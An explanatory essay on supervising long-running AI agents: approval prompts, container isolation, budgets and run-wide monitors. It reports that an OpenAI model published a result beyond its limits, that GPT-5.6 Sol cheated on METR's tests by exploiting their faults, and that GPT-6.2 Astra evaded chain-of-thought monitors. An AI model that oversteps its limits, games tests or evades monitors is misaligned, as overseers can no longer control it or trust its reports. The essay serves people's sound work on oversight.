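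Sessions went better when the person seemed to know the subject. By the strictest measure of success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, users the model rated as novices succeeded 15% of the time, and those it rated intermediate or higher succeeded 28% to 33% of the time. In sessions that ran into trouble, the figures were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. A supervisor who understands the mathematics may therefore be better at rescuing a run. However, the model judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by who corrected whom, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert.

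Supervisors of long runs have to work from condensed records. The agent writes some of these, such as progress files and final summaries. The software around it produces others, including the harness's command log, the bill, and the Git history. Mishra-Sharma monitored his cosmology agent through its code changes. An independent record lets a supervisor check a claim without reading the whole run. For example, if an agent reports that it checked a formula for every m up to 100, the log should contain the command that did so and its output.

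### Approval, isolation and budgets

The strictest form of control is to have a person approve each command before the harness runs it. This is sensible when the agent is working on files with no backup, but it defeats the purpose of a long run. During the day and a half of the second zeta session, Sumner would have had to answer more than one request a minute. The run would also have stopped whenever he slept, and the subagent E2 worked at night.

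Approval also protects less than it appears to. A request to run `python3 check.py` shows the script's name but not its contents, which the agent may have changed since the last approval. After approving 200 harmless requests, a person is unlikely to study the next one. The requests also concern execution, which people mostly leave to Claude anyway. A common compromise is to let the agent read files and compile proofs freely, and require approval only before it deletes, installs or sends something. In the circle-packing experiment, the researchers turned off all approval requests.

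A more practical approach is to give the agent a machine that its owner can do without. The commands below do this with Docker, a program that creates containers, which are closed-off environments with their own files. In the commands, `lean-mathlib` stands for a prepared copy of Lean and Mathlib.

```
$ docker run -d --rm --name proof --network none \
    -v "$PWD/papers:/papers:ro" lean-mathlib sleep 72h
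$ docker exec -w /work proof lake env lean Proof.lean
$ docker cp proof:/work/Proof.lean .
```

The first command starts a container with no network connection. Programs inside the container can read a folder of papers but cannot change it (`ro` means "read-only") or see the owner's other files. The second command compiles a proof inside the container, and the third copies the proof out. The harness has to run outside the container and pass commands in, because it needs a network connection to reach the model, which runs on its provider's computers. After 72 hours, Docker deletes the container and everything in it.

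If an agent running in a container ruins its copy of Mathlib, the owner can start another container. But someone must first install every program the agent might need, and any work that nobody has copied out by the end of the 72 hours is lost. The agent also can't use the owner's other files and programs, which were a reason for choosing a terminal agent. A container shares its host computer's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let the agent reach the host. A separate machine is safer but costs more. Neither option stops the agent from acting on a computing cluster or public website if the owner gives it the password.

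Cutting an agent's network connection prevents it from publishing anything or contacting other systems, but also from searching the literature, which the agents did in both the zeta run and the circle-packing experiment. Adamczewski and Bloom supplied a library of preprints instead, but it ends in 2022, so an agent could prove a theorem from 2024 and have no way to find out that it was already known. Someone with a connection then has to search the more recent literature. Another option is to allow connections only to a short list of sites, which restores some of both the usefulness and the risk.

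A budget for money and time limits the loss from an unproductive run. A spending cap is safest when it uses the provider's actual charges, since GPT-6 Astra overspent in its benchmark run when the harness counted tokens at the wrong price. The cap should also cover all subagents together, because an agent can unintentionally bypass a per-subagent limit by starting more of them. A tight budget will sometimes end a run that was about to succeed, and a correctly priced cap would probably have stopped the disproof of Erdős problem 1. Budgets also don't protect against harmful actions that cost very little, such as deleting a folder.

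### The pause at OpenAI

Even a company that builds these models can have trouble enforcing such limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI designed this general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods and gave some staff monitored access to it. During this internal use, the model sometimes acted outside its limits. For example, while working on a public contest to train small language models, it published a result that it was supposed to share only within the company.

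The published result was a real improvement in training, so it would have passed a correctness check. OpenAI withdrew it quickly but could not reverse the disclosure the way it might have restored a deleted file from a backup. Other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it.

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, changed the model and the safeguards, and later restored limited access. It drew two lessons that matter for any long-running agent.

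One problem was that the model remembered instructions less well as runs got longer. OpenAI trained it to remember them better and reports that it then followed them for longer, but doesn't explain why it had forgotten them. In terminal agents, one possible cause is that early instructions are lost when the harness summarises a long conversation. Removing network access still works if the model forgets an instruction such as "do not publish anything". This is a reason to enforce the most important rules outside the model and to repeat the others in a file that the harness keeps in the model's context.

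A sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each action looks acceptable on its own. Most permission systems check one command at a time, so an agent allowed to rent a computer for up to $5 without asking could do so a hundred times and spend $500 without breaking the rule. In a harmless real example, agents spent twelve days formalising a paper on irrational sums. Each of their repairs addressed an actual problem, but together the repairs took the project away from the theorem.

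OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it happens. If the agent seems to be about to bypass a restriction, the monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. The company also made it easier for users to inspect the agent's actions in a long session, and turned the failures it had observed into new tests.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI reran a few tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new system caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those it missed were of low severity. It doesn't give the rates before or after, the number of tasks, or who judged the severity. The model's behavior also varies between runs, so some of the original failures may not have recurred. OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed, but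 it could have reported the same thing if the monitor had missed one.

The monitor can also interrupt agents unnecessarily. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing these interruptions. A false alarm at midnight can leave an agent idle until morning, and frequent false alarms may lead users to dismiss the alerts. We cannot estimate how much of a day-long run a mathematician would lose to false alarms without knowing how many there are.

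### When rule-breaking spoils the measurement

METR came closer to quantifying such behaviour in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

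According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first step is to estimate how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, at which the agent's chance of success is one half, and b determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the agent runs. Because the agent fails half of the tasks of that length, the horizon is also not how long one can safely leave it alone.

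METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate of the horizon depended almost entirely on how to count these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
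|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The lowest of the three estimates puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of them reliable. Counting cheated attempts as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

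Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If b is 1, for simplicity, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours completes a 16-hour task 41% of the time, and one with a horizon of 270 hours completes it 94% of the time. On five such tasks, the first model would average about two successes and the second nearly five. The human times are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

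These tests also show that a passing result proves something only if the agent cannot interfere with the check or learn the answers from it. METR's software tasks have definite pass criteria, much like a proof that must compile, but GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes met them without doing the task. This is why Comparator runs where the agent cannot access it.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR warned that if later models seemed to misbehave much less, they might only have learned to hide it. The OpenAI documentation that thezvi quotes partly supports this worry. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works towards its answer.

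METR's independence was limited because OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, after METR added tasks that take people much longer and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That report doesn't settle which of the three June figures was right, since it concerns another model and a different set of tasks.

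Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

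OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is growing and that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do alone. Others interpret the gap differently. When an agent is left on an open problem over a weekend, the riskiest decisions are about planning, such as whether to spend another day on a lemma or whether a whole approach has failed. METR finds this kind of judgement the hardest to score, and people still make most such judgements in ordinary coding sessions.
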